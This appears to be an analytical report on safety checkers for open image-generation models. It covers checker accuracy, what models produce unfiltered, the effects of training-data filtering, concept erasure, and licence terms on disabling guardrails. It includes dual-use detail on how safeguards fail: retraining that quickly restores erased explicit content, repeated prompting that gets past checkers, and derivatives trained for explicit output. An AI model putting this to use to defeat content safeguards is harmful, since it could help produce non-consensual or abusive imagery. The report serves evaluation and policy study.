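The most detailed test uses pictures from a public contest held in 2023. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Nibbler*, invited people to find harmless-looking prompts that led image models to produce unsafe pictures. Five trained raters then judged each of the 1,518 pictures that participants submitted. The researchers counted a picture as safe if at least three raters called it safe, and otherwise as unsafe. They also ran the Stable Diffusion checker on the pictures. They report the results as percentages, which give roughly these numbers:

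| Raters' verdict | Checker flagged | Checker let through |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 428 | 642 |
| Safe | 20 | 428 |

The checker caught 40% of the pictures that raters marked as unsafe and wrongly flagged about 4% of the safe ones. It missed so many partly because the raters also counted violence, hate symbols and stereotypes as unsafe, which the checker was never meant to block.

Coverage can't explain all of it, though. At least three raters found sexual content in 769 of the pictures. The checker correctly flagged only 428 pictures in total, so even if all of them were among the 769, its recall on sexual pictures was only 56%.

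Those pictures weren't especially hard to recognise. Quaye and colleagues also ran seven proprietary image classifiers, which together caught 99.5% of the pictures that at least two raters considered sexual. The classifiers also flagged about 13% of the safe pictures, roughly three times the checker's rate, so some of their advantage came from being stricter.

The sample may understate how well the checker works. The pictures came from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, accessed through services that had some filters of their own. If one of those filters was the checker or something like it, participants never saw the explicit pictures that it catches most easily. One person also submitted more than a third of the pictures, so the results partly reflect that person's choice of subjects.

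In a newer test, *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with human labels on 400 pictures from recent open models. The Stable Diffusion checker agreed with the labels on 59.0% of the pictures, similar to its 56% in the contest data. A classifier from earlier research agreed on 73.5%, and the Moderation API on 89.2%. These figures are less informative than recall because both tests covered violence and hate as well as sex, and because a checker can score well on agreement by passing everything in a set of mostly safe pictures.

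The developers of one safer variant of Stable Diffusion considered the checker's false-positive rate too high to use it in their own measurements, though they thought it suitable for warning users. The 4% rate from the contest may still seem too low to explain so many complaints, and the rate for ordinary pictures is probably lower, because a participant had submitted each of the safe pictures in the contest as harmful.

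Even a low false-positive rate can mean that most black images are mistakes, because most of the pictures people make are harmless. In an invented example, someone makes 10,000 pictures, 100 of them explicit, and the checker has a recall of 56% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It blocks 56 explicit pictures and 99 harmless ones, so nearly two-thirds of the black images are mistakes. The black images make up 1.55% of all the pictures, close to the 1.76% that came back black in the set of 260,000 synthetic images. Users could therefore be right that the checker kept blocking innocent pictures, even if it blocked only a small share of them.

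### Newer classifiers

Developers who want a check today can choose from many newer classifiers, but some of these also miss most sexual pictures. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested three of them on 1,500 generated pictures that people had labelled. The table gives the results for sexual content, where precision is the share of flagged pictures that were sexual. The false-positive rates follow from the other two columns and the number of pictures annotators considered sexual, about 183.

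| Classifier | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 30.4% | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 70.7% | 64.7% | 5% |
| ShieldGemma | 20.1% | 10.0% | 25% |

ShieldGemma, an open-weight classifier from Google, did no better than guessing on these pictures. OpenAI's tool was almost never wrong when it flagged something, but it missed 70% of the sexual pictures. The researchers counted even "mild" content as unsafe, and about 56 of the 183 sexual pictures were mild. If the tool missed all of the mild ones, it still caught only 44% of the stronger ones.

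The tool missed sexual pictures mostly because of the threshold. It scored a randomly chosen sexual picture higher than a randomly chosen non-sexual one 92% of the time. But the researchers counted a picture as flagged only if it scored above 0.5, and many sexual pictures scored below that. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also flagged more non-sexual pictures.

None of the three did well in every category. OpenAI's tool had the highest recall for violence, at 68.6%, but caught only 4.3% of the pictures that annotators considered hate speech. On harmful stereotypes, all three performed at or slightly below chance.

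Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, measured how much a filter reduces a model's unsafe output, which comes closer to showing what disabling a filter would change. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on risky prompts, made two pictures for each, and counted a prompt as successful if either picture was unsafe. With no filter, 97.6% of the prompts for explicit pornography succeeded. An image filter that uses CLIP, as the Stable Diffusion checker does, cut this to 17.2%. The same filter barely reduced the rate for weapons and conflict, from 84.6% to 81.6%.

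With the other image filter, built for violence and other disturbing material, 83.4% of the pornography prompts succeeded, but only 18.0% of those for bloody content did. Combining both image filters with two prompt filters cut the average success rate across all 14 categories from 79.0% to 8.9%. One of the prompt filters was a list of forbidden words that the researchers compiled for these categories, so it would probably do worse on prompts from elsewhere. It also let through many adversarial prompts, which are written to make a model produce unsafe images.

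In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, a filter helped less. On one set of prompts, it reduced the average unsafe score of Bagel, an open model from ByteDance, from 0.473 to 0.267. Those prompts covered violence, hate and politics as well as sex, so much of the remaining unsafe content may have been of kinds the filter doesn't check for.

Classifiers may also misjudge generated pictures because they were trained mostly on photographs. *UnsafeBench* (2024), which introduced a set of 10,000 labelled pictures for testing classifiers, found that AI-generated pictures tend to be noisier and more complex than real ones and differ in subject matter. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the poor results in their test.

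Error rates also vary with who is pictured. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) found that three widely used classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, even when the women were pictured in everyday activities. The classifiers also made more mistakes on images of younger people and people with lighter skin. Someone who mostly generates images of women would therefore have more images wrongly blocked than the average rate suggests, and more reason to turn the check off.

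Small gains in recall matter a great deal against a persistent user, who can keep generating pictures. If a checker catches 56% of explicit pictures and misses the rest at random, one gets through after an average of 2.3 attempts. At the 99.5% recall of the proprietary classifiers, the average would be 200. The true numbers could be lower because misses aren't random, and a prompt that gets past a checker once will probably do so again. Someone who wanted explicit pictures from Stable Diffusion 1 could have got some with the checker on, so switching it off mainly saved them time.

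### What models produce with no filter

Giakoumoglou and colleagues also tested five open models with their external filters off. Two were derivatives whose makers advertise that they can produce explicit pictures. Annotators labelled 50 pictures per model for each type of prompt, and the researchers ran OpenAI's moderation tool on a much larger set. The table shows the results for adversarial prompts seeking sexual content.

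| Model | Annotators found sexual content | OpenAI's tool flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 66% | 10.4% |
| Derivative of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 54% | 45.8% |
| Derivative of SDXL | 50% | 32.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 36% | 10.4% |
| SDXL | 32% | 10.6% |

The researchers conclude that the derivatives are especially likely to produce explicit pictures. The tool's figures strongly support this, but the annotators found sexual content most often in pictures from FLUX.1-dev, an original model. Perhaps FLUX.1-dev often produced mild sexual content while the derivatives produced more graphic pictures, which the tool detects more easily. Both the tool and the annotators found sexual content more often in pictures from SDXL's derivative than in those from SDXL, although with 50 pictures from each model, the annotators' 18-point difference could be due to chance.

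The tool flagged about 85% as many pictures from the Stable Diffusion 1.5 derivative as the annotators' rate would predict, but only about 16% as many from FLUX.1-dev. A classifier that works well with one model may work badly with another, so developers can't assume that the 2022 checker is as accurate on newer models as it is on Stable Diffusion 1.

For every model in the test, between 74% and 98% of the pictures from adversarial prompts for gore contained violence, which the Stable Diffusion checker does not flag.

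Annotators rated 30.9% of FLUX.1-dev's harmful pictures as clearly realistic, about half the rate for its safe ones. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, they rated only 1.7% of the harmful pictures as clearly realistic. Realism matters most for political fakes and sexual pictures of real people, though an unconvincing picture can still humiliate the person it depicts.

Zhang and colleagues compared eight open models and concluded that more capable models are riskier. The table lists the models from least to most capable, with the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe picture in two attempts.

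| Model | Explicit pornography | Average of 14 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 97.6% | 79.0% |
| PixArt-alpha | 20.8% | 77.4% |
| SDXL | 70.7% | 82.0% |
| FLUX | 95.5% | 88.9% |
| CogView4 | 76.0% | 88.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 83.4% | 92.3% |
| Janus-Pro | 97.4% | 88.8% |
| HiDream | 78.1% | 90.3% |

The averages mostly support the conclusion, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between capability and average risk, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly and 0 that they are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better models follow instructions more closely, so they can draw things that older models get wrong, such as a logo or a theft in progress.

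For explicit pornography, the correlation is only 0.10. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the oldest and weakest of the eight, had the highest rate. Drawing a nude evidently doesn't take an advanced model, and several developers seem to have limited this kind of content in the weights. PixArt-alpha's pictures often failed to match explicit requests, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of deliberate suppression. Risk grew in categories that the Stable Diffusion checker doesn't cover.

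The comparison has some weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that had already produced the intended unsafe content with Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, which inflates those two models' scores. The trend remains when both models are excluded, and the correlation for the other six rises to 0.94. The capability ranking comes from HiDream's developers, who placed their own model first. Making two pictures per prompt also raises every figure. If the two attempts are independent, PixArt-alpha's 20.8% of prompts corresponds to about 11% of pictures.

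Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, found a similar trend over time. They gave the same prompts, nine-tenths of them adversarial, to 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points per year of release, with hateful content and self-harm rising fastest. A single classifier judged the pictures, so part of the rise could come from newer models drawing unsafe content more recognisably. Still, together with Zhang and colleagues' comparison, this suggests that a check for nudity alone covers a shrinking share of the unsafe content a model can produce without a check.

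*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* tested seven open models with all external safety mechanisms off, producing 82,880 pictures. The five multimodal language models, which handle both text and pictures, generally produced more unsafe content than the two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The same work offers a rough comparison with DALL·E 2, a service whose filters users can't remove. Across five sets of prompts, DALL·E 2's average unsafe score never exceeded 0.063, largely because its filters rejected many requests before it made a picture. FLUX.1-schnell, an open model, scored up to 0.490. Filters don't account for the whole gap, because the models themselves are different.

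### Derivatives on Hugging Face

Most tests cover a few well-known models, while people download thousands of derivatives. *Open Models, Open Risks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 200 image models from Hugging Face with three kinds of adversarial prompts. No other test covers nearly as many of the models that people share.

Researchers usually measure attack success by running a classifier on each picture and counting every one it flags. Han and colleagues found that this substantially overstates the practical risk from shared models, because some flagged pictures have little to do with the request and others are badly distorted. They introduced a stricter measure, Advanced ASR (for "attack success rate"), which counts a picture only if it is unsafe, matches the request and looks plausible.

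Suppose a model receives 100 adversarial prompts and a classifier flags 50 of the resulting pictures. The usual success rate counts all 50 and is 50%. A stricter rate excludes flagged pictures that don't match the prompt or are too garbled to make out, so if there are 15 of the first kind and another 10 of the second, it falls to 25%. The stricter rate matters most for derivative models, since amateur retraining can leave a model that draws one subject well and others badly.

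By this measure, many of the derivatives stayed meaningfully safe even without a separate safeguard. Others were high-risk. Some of these openly advertised explicit content, and some looked harmless until systematic testing revealed their unsafe behaviour. Han and colleagues traced the high-risk models to the circumstances of their release and reported them to Hugging Face.

This is some of the best evidence that a model used without a filter won't always draw whatever it is asked to. A person may run a derivative with no check and still find that it handles explicit requests poorly. But that may be more because the model is unable to draw explicit pictures than because of any safeguard. The stricter measure counts a model as safe if it tries to draw an explicit picture and produces a mess, just as it does a model whose developer removed such content from its training data. Both protect people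 for now, but improving the first model could remove that protection.

Users who choose a harmless-looking derivative for its landscapes or its style have no warning that it is more likely to produce unsafe pictures than the original, and its maker may not know either. Friedrich and colleagues trained a model on data from which they had removed all the images flagged as unsafe. Retraining it on entirely safe pictures still raised its share of unsafe output by 8.7 percentage points. Ordinary retraining can therefore unintentionally weaken a limit in the weights.

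A count of models also doesn't measure how many people use each one. If most derivatives are fairly safe but the high-risk ones are more popular, a typical download could be riskier than a typical model. Hawkins and colleagues' download figures for Hugging Face models with sexual titles suggest that this happens to some extent.

Han and colleagues' correction also applies to other tests that rely only on a classifier, including the 17-model comparison, whose percentages may be too high. Classifiers can also undercount. OpenAI's tool missed most of the sexual pictures in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' sample. Rankings and trends from these tests are therefore more reliable than the percentages.

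### Adversarial prompts and ordinary use

The choice of prompts affects the results at least as much as the choice of model. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, the same classifier gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large an average unsafe score of 0.012 on prompts drawn from toxic 4chan posts and 0.410 on prompts the researchers built from a template.

Models without a filter rarely produce anything unsafe from harmless prompts. *On the Generation of Unsafe Images and Hateful Memes From Text-To-Image Models* (Qu, 2023) reports a rate of 0.5% across several models. Friedrich and colleagues found about 1% in the models they trained, whether or not the training data included unsafe pictures. Giakoumoglou and colleagues used ordinary news captions as prompts, and about 1% of the pictures had sexual content. The three tests used different models and definitions, so their agreement is fairly reassuring.

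The check does only a little for someone who never asks for explicit pictures. If 1% of pictures are sexual by accident, a person who makes 50 has about a 40% chance of getting at least one. A checker that catches 56% of sexual pictures would lower that chance to about 20%. The reduction could matter a good deal in a classroom or a public demo, but an adult working alone may not think it worth the false positives.

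How much disabling the check changes users' combined output depends mainly on what they request. Suppose an unfiltered model produces sexual content for half of sexual requests, roughly the average in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' test, and for 1% of other requests. If 73% of requests are sexual, as in the log from AI Forensics' decoy apps, about 37% of the pictures will be sexual. If only 5% of requests are sexual, about 3.5% of the pictures will be. Nobody has published what share of requests are sexual among people who run models at home, so laboratory rates can't be converted into a number of explicit pictures.

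Laboratory tests can also understate what a determined person can generate. Researchers usually make one or two pictures per prompt with a model as released, but a home user can try dozens of times, reword the request, add a LoRA or switch to a derivative trained for explicit pictures. A model that refuses or garbles most adversarial prompts in a test may therefore still produce what that person wants, even though, for most other users, it hardly ever produces anything a check would need to block.

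## Filtering the training data instead: Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 compared

A model trained on few explicit pictures should be bad at drawing them, whether or not a safety check is running. Version 1 of Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, was trained on data that included explicit pictures and came with a removable check. For version 2, released on 24 November 2022, the company filtered the training data instead.

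Anyone could download either version, so comparing the images people made with them is a natural experiment that may show the effect of filtering the training data. The comparison is imperfect because Stability AI changed several other things at the same time.

Both versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned pictures from the web. LAION, the organisation behind it, supplies a classifier that estimates the probability that a picture is unsafe. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card* gives a strict cut-off of 0.1 for version 2. If the estimates are accurate, 85 of every 100 pictures with a probability of 0.15 are harmless, but the filter would remove all 100.

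### The protests and Stability AI's defence

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, told users that the filter was meant to protect against child abuse rather than to censor nudity. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model", he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He was presumably worried that a model that had learned to draw both could combine them. The case for filtering grew stronger when Thiel (2023) found hundreds of instances of known child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, as reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*.

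Some users called the change censorship. Unstable Diffusion, a community for AI-generated adult images, planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Mostaque replied that version 2 was like a pizza base that users could add toppings to by training it further, and that adding content to a model was much easier than removing it. This was a reasonable answer to people who wanted nudity for art, but it also implied that the filter could not keep explicit content out permanently.

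A reader commenting on The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* explained why an open release might need this kind of filter. Midjourney, a closed service, could train on explicit pictures because it could block prompts on its own servers, whereas Stability AI could not moderate prompts on other people's computers. The reader thought that only companies could afford to train the missing content back in, but LoRAs soon made that cheap.

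According to The Algorithmic Bridge, users were angriest about losing artists' names, not nudity. Many had been asking for pictures in the style of the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski, and his name no longer had any effect. Fortune (2022) reported that the cause was a change in how the model encoded prompts, not filtering. Version 2 replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, a new text encoder from LAION. Mostaque said CLIP had learned from many more celebrities and artists.

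The filter also removed images that Stability AI had not meant to exclude. The company acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people" in the training data, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Thirteen days after version 2, the company released version 2.1, which it had trained further with a looser filter that produced fewer false positives. Users cannot correct for an overly strict training filter by changing a setting, the way they can switch off a safety checker.

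The filter also let some explicit material through. Microsoft's copy of the version 2.1 model card describes the filtering as an attempt to "partially mitigate" the problem of adult content in the data. A user in the fast.ai forum thread *Stable Diffusion v2* reported that making NSFW pictures with the new model was "trivial", and copied version 1's checker into a Twitter bot to catch them.

### Explicit content on Civitai

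Kamachee and colleagues compared how much explicit content people posted on Civitai for each version. They searched for images using three plain terms for nudity and NSFW content, and counted derivative models separately. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search hits for explicit images | At least 179,345 | 128 | At least 1,401 |
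| NSFW models | 37,075 | 186 | 199 |
| NSFW models per other model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| Other models | About 75,700 | About 930 | About 81 |

Version 2 had 199 times fewer NSFW models than version 1, and Kamachee and colleagues call it a notable success for data filtering. Most of that gap, however, reflects how few people built anything on version 2, since harmless models based on it were also about 81 times rarer. If version 2 had attracted as many harmless models as version 1 and kept its ratio of 0.20 NSFW models per harmless one, it would have had about 15,100 NSFW models instead of 186. That would still be 59% fewer than version 1 had, a substantial reduction but far smaller than 199-fold.

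Some people trained explicit content back into version 2. About a sixth of the models based on it were NSFW, compared with a third of those based on version 1.

The image counts are harder to interpret. They add up the hits for three terms, so a picture that matched two of them counts twice. One of the searches for version 1 also reached the site's display limit of 100,000, so the true gap is probably larger. Kamachee and colleagues don't give a count of harmless images. If those were also 81 times rarer for version 2, explicit images would still be 17 times rarer than expected from its low popularity. That would suggest that the filter affected ordinary users' pictures more than it affected the people who retrain models, which is plausible because retraining can restore what the filter removed. But the number of images may not closely follow the number of models.

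### Why so few people used version 2

The filter could still account for much of the 81-fold gap in harmless models if it was the reason people avoided version 2. For some users it clearly was. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that version 2 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". Thiel reported in 2023 that version 1.5 was still the most popular model for explicit pictures because users were dissatisfied with the later, more filtered versions. The filter also made the model worse at drawing people, which put off users with no interest in nudity.

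The new encoder was another cause. Willison (2022), in *29th November 2022*, called version 2 "a very different model" and noted that many old prompting tricks had stopped working. According to the developers' release notes, *Stable Diffusion 2.0* (2022), its U-Net had as many parameters as version 1.5's, but they had trained it from scratch. Add-ons for version 1 therefore didn't work with version 2, and anyone who switched had to give up the ones they had collected. Version 2 did offer larger pictures and a tool for enlarging them further, among other things, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*.

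Version 2.1 is a rough test of these explanations. It drew people better and responded to many of the old prompts again, but it doesn't seem to have made the version 2 family popular, since the Civitai counts for that family include 2.1. Perhaps users had already made up their minds about version 2, or perhaps the missing nudity and artists' names mattered more to them than the badly drawn people.

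The filter reduced the number of NSFW models by a factor of about 2.5 if it caused none of Stable Diffusion 2's unpopularity, and by a factor of 199 if it caused all of that unpopularity. The true figure is probably between the two, but the Civitai data can't narrow it down.

Neither factor measures a fall in the total amount of explicit material, because people who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1. According to a case study by the child-safety organisation Thorn, published by Partnership on AI (2024), version 1.5 was still being used to make child sexual abuse material two years after version 2 came out. Stability AI has said it did not release or maintain version 1.5, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Another company, Runway, created that version, although Stability AI paid for the computing power.

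A model trained on filtered data can be popular. Alibaba reported that it had scored all the training data for its open-weight video model Wan 2.1 and filtered out inappropriate content, but it gave no details. Kamachee and colleagues found that the Wan family nevertheless accounted for 62% of search hits for NSFW video models on Civitai and an archive of it, and 41% of hits for other video models. Alibaba did not reply to their questions. A developer's statement that it filtered the data is therefore of little use without the threshold it used and some test of the finished model.

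### A controlled test of filtering

Friedrich and colleagues avoided most of these complications by training the same model several times and changing only the data. They started with 7.94 million captioned pictures, all AI-generated. A classifier called LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of them as unsafe. They removed the flagged pictures for one model and kept them for another. For two more, they duplicated flagged pictures to raise their share to 5% and 9.6%.

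Each model was trained for 100,000 steps and then generated 10,000 images, 90% of them from adversarial prompts. LlavaGuard classified the images, counting violence, weapons, hate and several other categories as unsafe. The last column of the table combines the two categories closest to what version 2's filter targeted.

| Training pictures flagged | All unsafe output | Nudity and sexual content |
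|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 5.1% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 9.0% |

Unsafe output rose with the share of flagged pictures in the training data, then levelled off. On a smaller set of prompts, two separate training runs gave almost the same results: about 16% unsafe output with no flagged pictures, 20% with 1.2% flagged and 25–26% with 9.6% flagged. In further repeats, five versions of the filtered model averaged between 14.5% and 19.3%, while five trained on the unfiltered data averaged between 21.6% and 22.0%. Filtering therefore reduced unsafe output every time, by about two to seven percentage points.

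Removing the flagged pictures cut nudity and sexual content by about a third. The NSFW ratio for Stable Diffusion 2 was nearly 60% lower than for version 1. Stability AI's stricter filter, its new encoder and the kind of people who chose version 2 could each explain some of this drop.

The proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 flagged pictures, 20.6% of the output was unsafe when the training set had 7.94 million pictures, and 26.2% when it had 1 million. Training for twice as long on data with the same proportion made almost no difference.

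Unlike Stability AI, Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from filtering. This is probably because they removed only 1.2% of the pictures, whereas Stability AI's low threshold also removed many harmless pictures of people. The study's quality scores also average over all kinds of subjects, so a decline in one kind might not show. Black Forest Labs, which filters the training data for its own models, employs Friedrich and supplied some of the study's computing power.

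### Where the remaining unsafe pictures come from

The model trained without any flagged pictures still produced unsafe output 16.6% of the time, nearly all of it in response to adversarial prompts.

The classifier might have missed some unsafe training pictures. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues kept only pictures that four different classifiers all considered safe, which removed nearly 15% of the supposedly clean set. The rate fell only to 13.6%. They also tried 1.5 million filtered photographs from the web, in case the AI-generated training pictures were the cause, and the rate rose to 23.1%.

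The text encoder explains part of the remainder. Developers usually use a ready-made encoder, which may have learned what explicit or violent words mean from data that the image filter never touched. When the researchers switched to an ordinary CLIP encoder, the rate fell from 16.6% to 14.7%. With SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to forget unsafe concepts, it fell to 9.6%. Some of the difference between Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 may therefore come from the new encoder rather than the filter.

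The researchers attribute the rest to the network that draws the picture, which can combine things it learned from harmless pictures into an unsafe one. A model trained on pictures of people, kitchen knives and red paint has learned most of what a violent scene requires. Mostaque's concern about having children and explicit content in one model was about this ability. The researchers reached this explanation mainly by ruling out others, so it is less certain than the figures.

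The 16.6% figure also depends on the classifier used. The Stable Diffusion safety checker flagged 9.2% of the same pictures, and ShieldGemma flagged 19.3%. LlavaGuard classified less than a third of the unsafe output as nudity or sexual content.

Chance plays a large part in whether the filtered model produces an unsafe picture. The researchers ran 256 prompts through it 16 times each. Of these prompts, 57% never produced an unsafe picture, 40% sometimes did, and 2% always did. A user who keeps trying would therefore get unsafe pictures from far more prompts than the average rate suggests.

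### Removing a concept from a finished model

Erasing a concept from a finished model costs far less than filtering the data and training from the beginning. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a widely used erasure method, compares two of the model's predictions as it turns noise into a picture, one with the unwanted concept as the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The difference between them points towards the concept, and training pushes the model the opposite way. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, give a version for recent models in which the target is

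$$v_{\text{target}} = v_{\varnothing} - \eta\,(v_c - v_{\varnothing})$$

where *v_c* is the original model's prediction for the concept, *v_∅* its prediction for an empty prompt, and *η* a number that sets how hard to push. Suppose that one value in the prediction is 2 for an empty prompt and 5 for "nudity". If *η* is 1, training aims for −1, which is as far below 2 as 5 is above it.

Ziv and Sharif tested ESD and other methods on recent open-weight models, using 1,000 explicit prompts. Some were "few-step" models, faster versions that make a picture in about four steps instead of several dozen. The table shows the share of pictures flagged by NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts, and by the Stable Diffusion 1 safety checker.

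| Model | NudeNet, before and after ESD | Safety checker, before and after ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 24% → 8% | 54% → 39% |
| Its fast version, Turbo | 32% → 15% | 66% → 57% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 26% → 6% | 61% → 33% |
| A fast version made by the researchers | 33% → 8% | 71% → 46% |

ESD removed between half and four-fifths of the nudity that NudeNet detected. The improvement was much smaller when measured with the safety checker, probably because the checker also responds to sexual themes in pictures without exposed body parts. Repeating a prompt also makes a flagged picture more likely. After ESD, NudeNet flagged 8% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but 26.5% of prompts produced at least one flagged picture in five tries.

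The fast versions were less safe to begin with and harder to fix. Ziv and Sharif found that small changes to the weights have larger effects in the most heavily accelerated models, which makes corrective training less stable. Methods like ESD also rely on the difference between the two predictions, which speeding up a model can distort. Their own method, designed for fast models, reduced NudeNet's detection rate for FLUX.1-schnell to 4.6%, compared with at least 16.1% for the earlier methods they tried. Fast models appeal to people with modest graphics cards, so older removal methods may work worst on some of the models that people are most likely to run at home.

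### How removed concepts return

Retraining can bring back a concept that a developer has removed. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *GIFT*. After the erasure method ESD had removed Van Gogh's style, the model relearned it within 100 steps of training on 20 pictures. Explicit content also returned quickly. Abdalla and colleagues conclude that restoring an erased art style is essentially no harder than retraining an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion.

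An earlier defence, IMMA, kept the concept from returning but also left the model bad at learning harmless subjects. This is a serious drawback for an open-weight model because many people download one to retrain it.

GIFT, the method that Kamachee and colleagues cite as resisting up to 2,500 steps of retraining, tries to avoid this by alternating between two tasks. The model trains normally on harmless pictures to preserve its abilities, and it trains on unwanted pictures with the goal reversed, so that its predictions for them get worse. The second task also pushes the model's internal responses to those pictures towards random noise. Otherwise, the model could draw the unwanted concept badly while its inner layers still held most of the information needed to relearn it.

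For the test on explicit content, Abdalla and colleagues split 40 pornographic pictures between building the defence and attacking it. Their sample pictures show the protected model still failing to produce explicit content after 2,500 steps, though it could learn a harmless subject. The comparison included no longer attack, so the protection may last beyond that point.

GIFT may also fail against a more serious attempt. The attack used fewer than 40 pictures, but someone making an explicit derivative for others to download could use thousands and train for much longer. Friedrich and colleagues' ordinary retraining ran for 20,000 steps on more than 3,000 pictures. In the art test, GIFT completely blocked Van Gogh's style for only about 600 steps. After that, the model began to reproduce its training pictures, although it still couldn't apply the style to a new subject such as a cat.

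The effect of retraining on harmless material is also uncertain. In Friedrich and colleagues' test, it made a filtered model less safe. Abdalla and colleagues found that 1,000 extra training steps on a harmless prompt strengthened GIFT's protection, and they left the reason to future work.

GIFT has so far handled only one concept at a time, and it needs representative examples of what it is meant to block. Researchers generally can't legally train on examples of child sexual abuse material. The method also protects only the copies a developer has treated. Abdalla and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but many people already have untreated copies of that model, so anyone who wants explicit pictures from it can use one of those instead of breaking the protection.

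## What licences and laws say about removing a check

A developer can't repair or retrieve copies of a model that people have already downloaded, but it can set conditions on their use through a licence. A few licences require a filter, and some versions of one such licence end a user's rights if they disable it. The EU, UK and US laws on sexual deepfakes mostly concern the pictures people make or share and the tools companies supply. None of these laws makes it an offence merely to switch off a check.

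### The Stable Diffusion licences

Stability AI released version 1 under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence. The RAIL Initiative, the group behind this type of licence, explains in *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* that it derives from the licence for BLOOM, a language model. Such licences let anyone use and redistribute a model free of charge but forbid certain uses.

The Stable Diffusion 1 licence forbids, among other things, using the model to break the law, exploit or harm minors, or defame or harass people. It doesn't mention the safety checker or ban nudity or pornography as such. This may be partly because it began as a licence for a text model. The researchers who disabled the checker to make chest X-rays therefore didn't break the licence by doing so. Making a sexual picture of a real person to harass them breaks it even with the checker on.

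The model card does describe the model as intended for use with the checker, but that is advice and not a licence term.

Anyone who retrains the model and shares the result must pass on the same use restrictions, according to SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide*. Those restrictions don't require keeping the checker, so makers of derivative models can leave it out.

The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise". A hosted service can do this by closing an account, but Stability AI cannot restrict a model on somebody's own computer.

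The *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022) has the same date as Stable Diffusion 2, and its preamble describes the aim of combining open release with responsible use. A technology lawyer's overview, published by Sonar, points out that RAIL licences don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. That definition rules out restrictions on what people use software for, so a developer who requires a filter can't call the model open source.

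### FLUX: a filter or a review

Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require companies that pay to run FLUX [dev] models on their own computers to either maintain content filters or review the outputs before distributing or displaying them. The *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* contain the same clause.

A company can comply without any automatic check if its staff review the pictures. Manual review is more practical for an advertising agency that makes 20 pictures a day than for an app that makes a million. Businesses that want to offer a FLUX [dev] model to their users through an API have to contact Black Forest Labs' sales team.

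The clause covers "unlawful or infringing content". That could include a copied cartoon character, which the Stable Diffusion 1 checker ignores, but it doesn't include the legal adult content that the checker blocks. A customer could therefore remove a general nudity filter and still comply, as long as another measure dealt with unlawful pictures.

Non-commercial users have a similar duty for at least one model. NVIDIA's copy of the model card for FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], an image editor, states that the licence requires filters or manual review, and that the download includes filters for illegal or infringing content. Developers who use the related [pro] model through Black Forest Labs' own service can't adjust or remove the filters for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, but with the open model the company can rely only on the licence to stop them.

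The original *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* offers the weights free for "non-commercial and non-production use". To download a later model, *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, from Hugging Face, people must log in, share their contact information and accept the licence and an acceptable use policy. This makes it harder for them to claim ignorance of the terms, but someone who gets a copy from a friend or another website can skip these steps.

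### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

The chipmaker NVIDIA also releases open-weight models, including the Cosmos family, which generates video. NVIDIA has changed its terms on disabling a safeguard several times in two years.

| Version | If a user disables a guardrail |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | No specific clause |
| April 2025 | The user's rights end automatically |
| October 2025 | The user's rights end automatically unless a substantially similar guardrail replaces it |
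| April 2026 (new agreement) | No specific clause |

NVIDIA (2024) ended a user's rights for bringing certain copyright or patent lawsuits, but that section did not mention guardrails. The April 2025 version also ended the rights of anyone who bypassed or disabled a guardrail or reduced its effectiveness, and it expressly covered the guardrail's settings. Under such a clause, raising a checker's thresholds until it rarely blocked anything would end a user's rights just as deleting it would.

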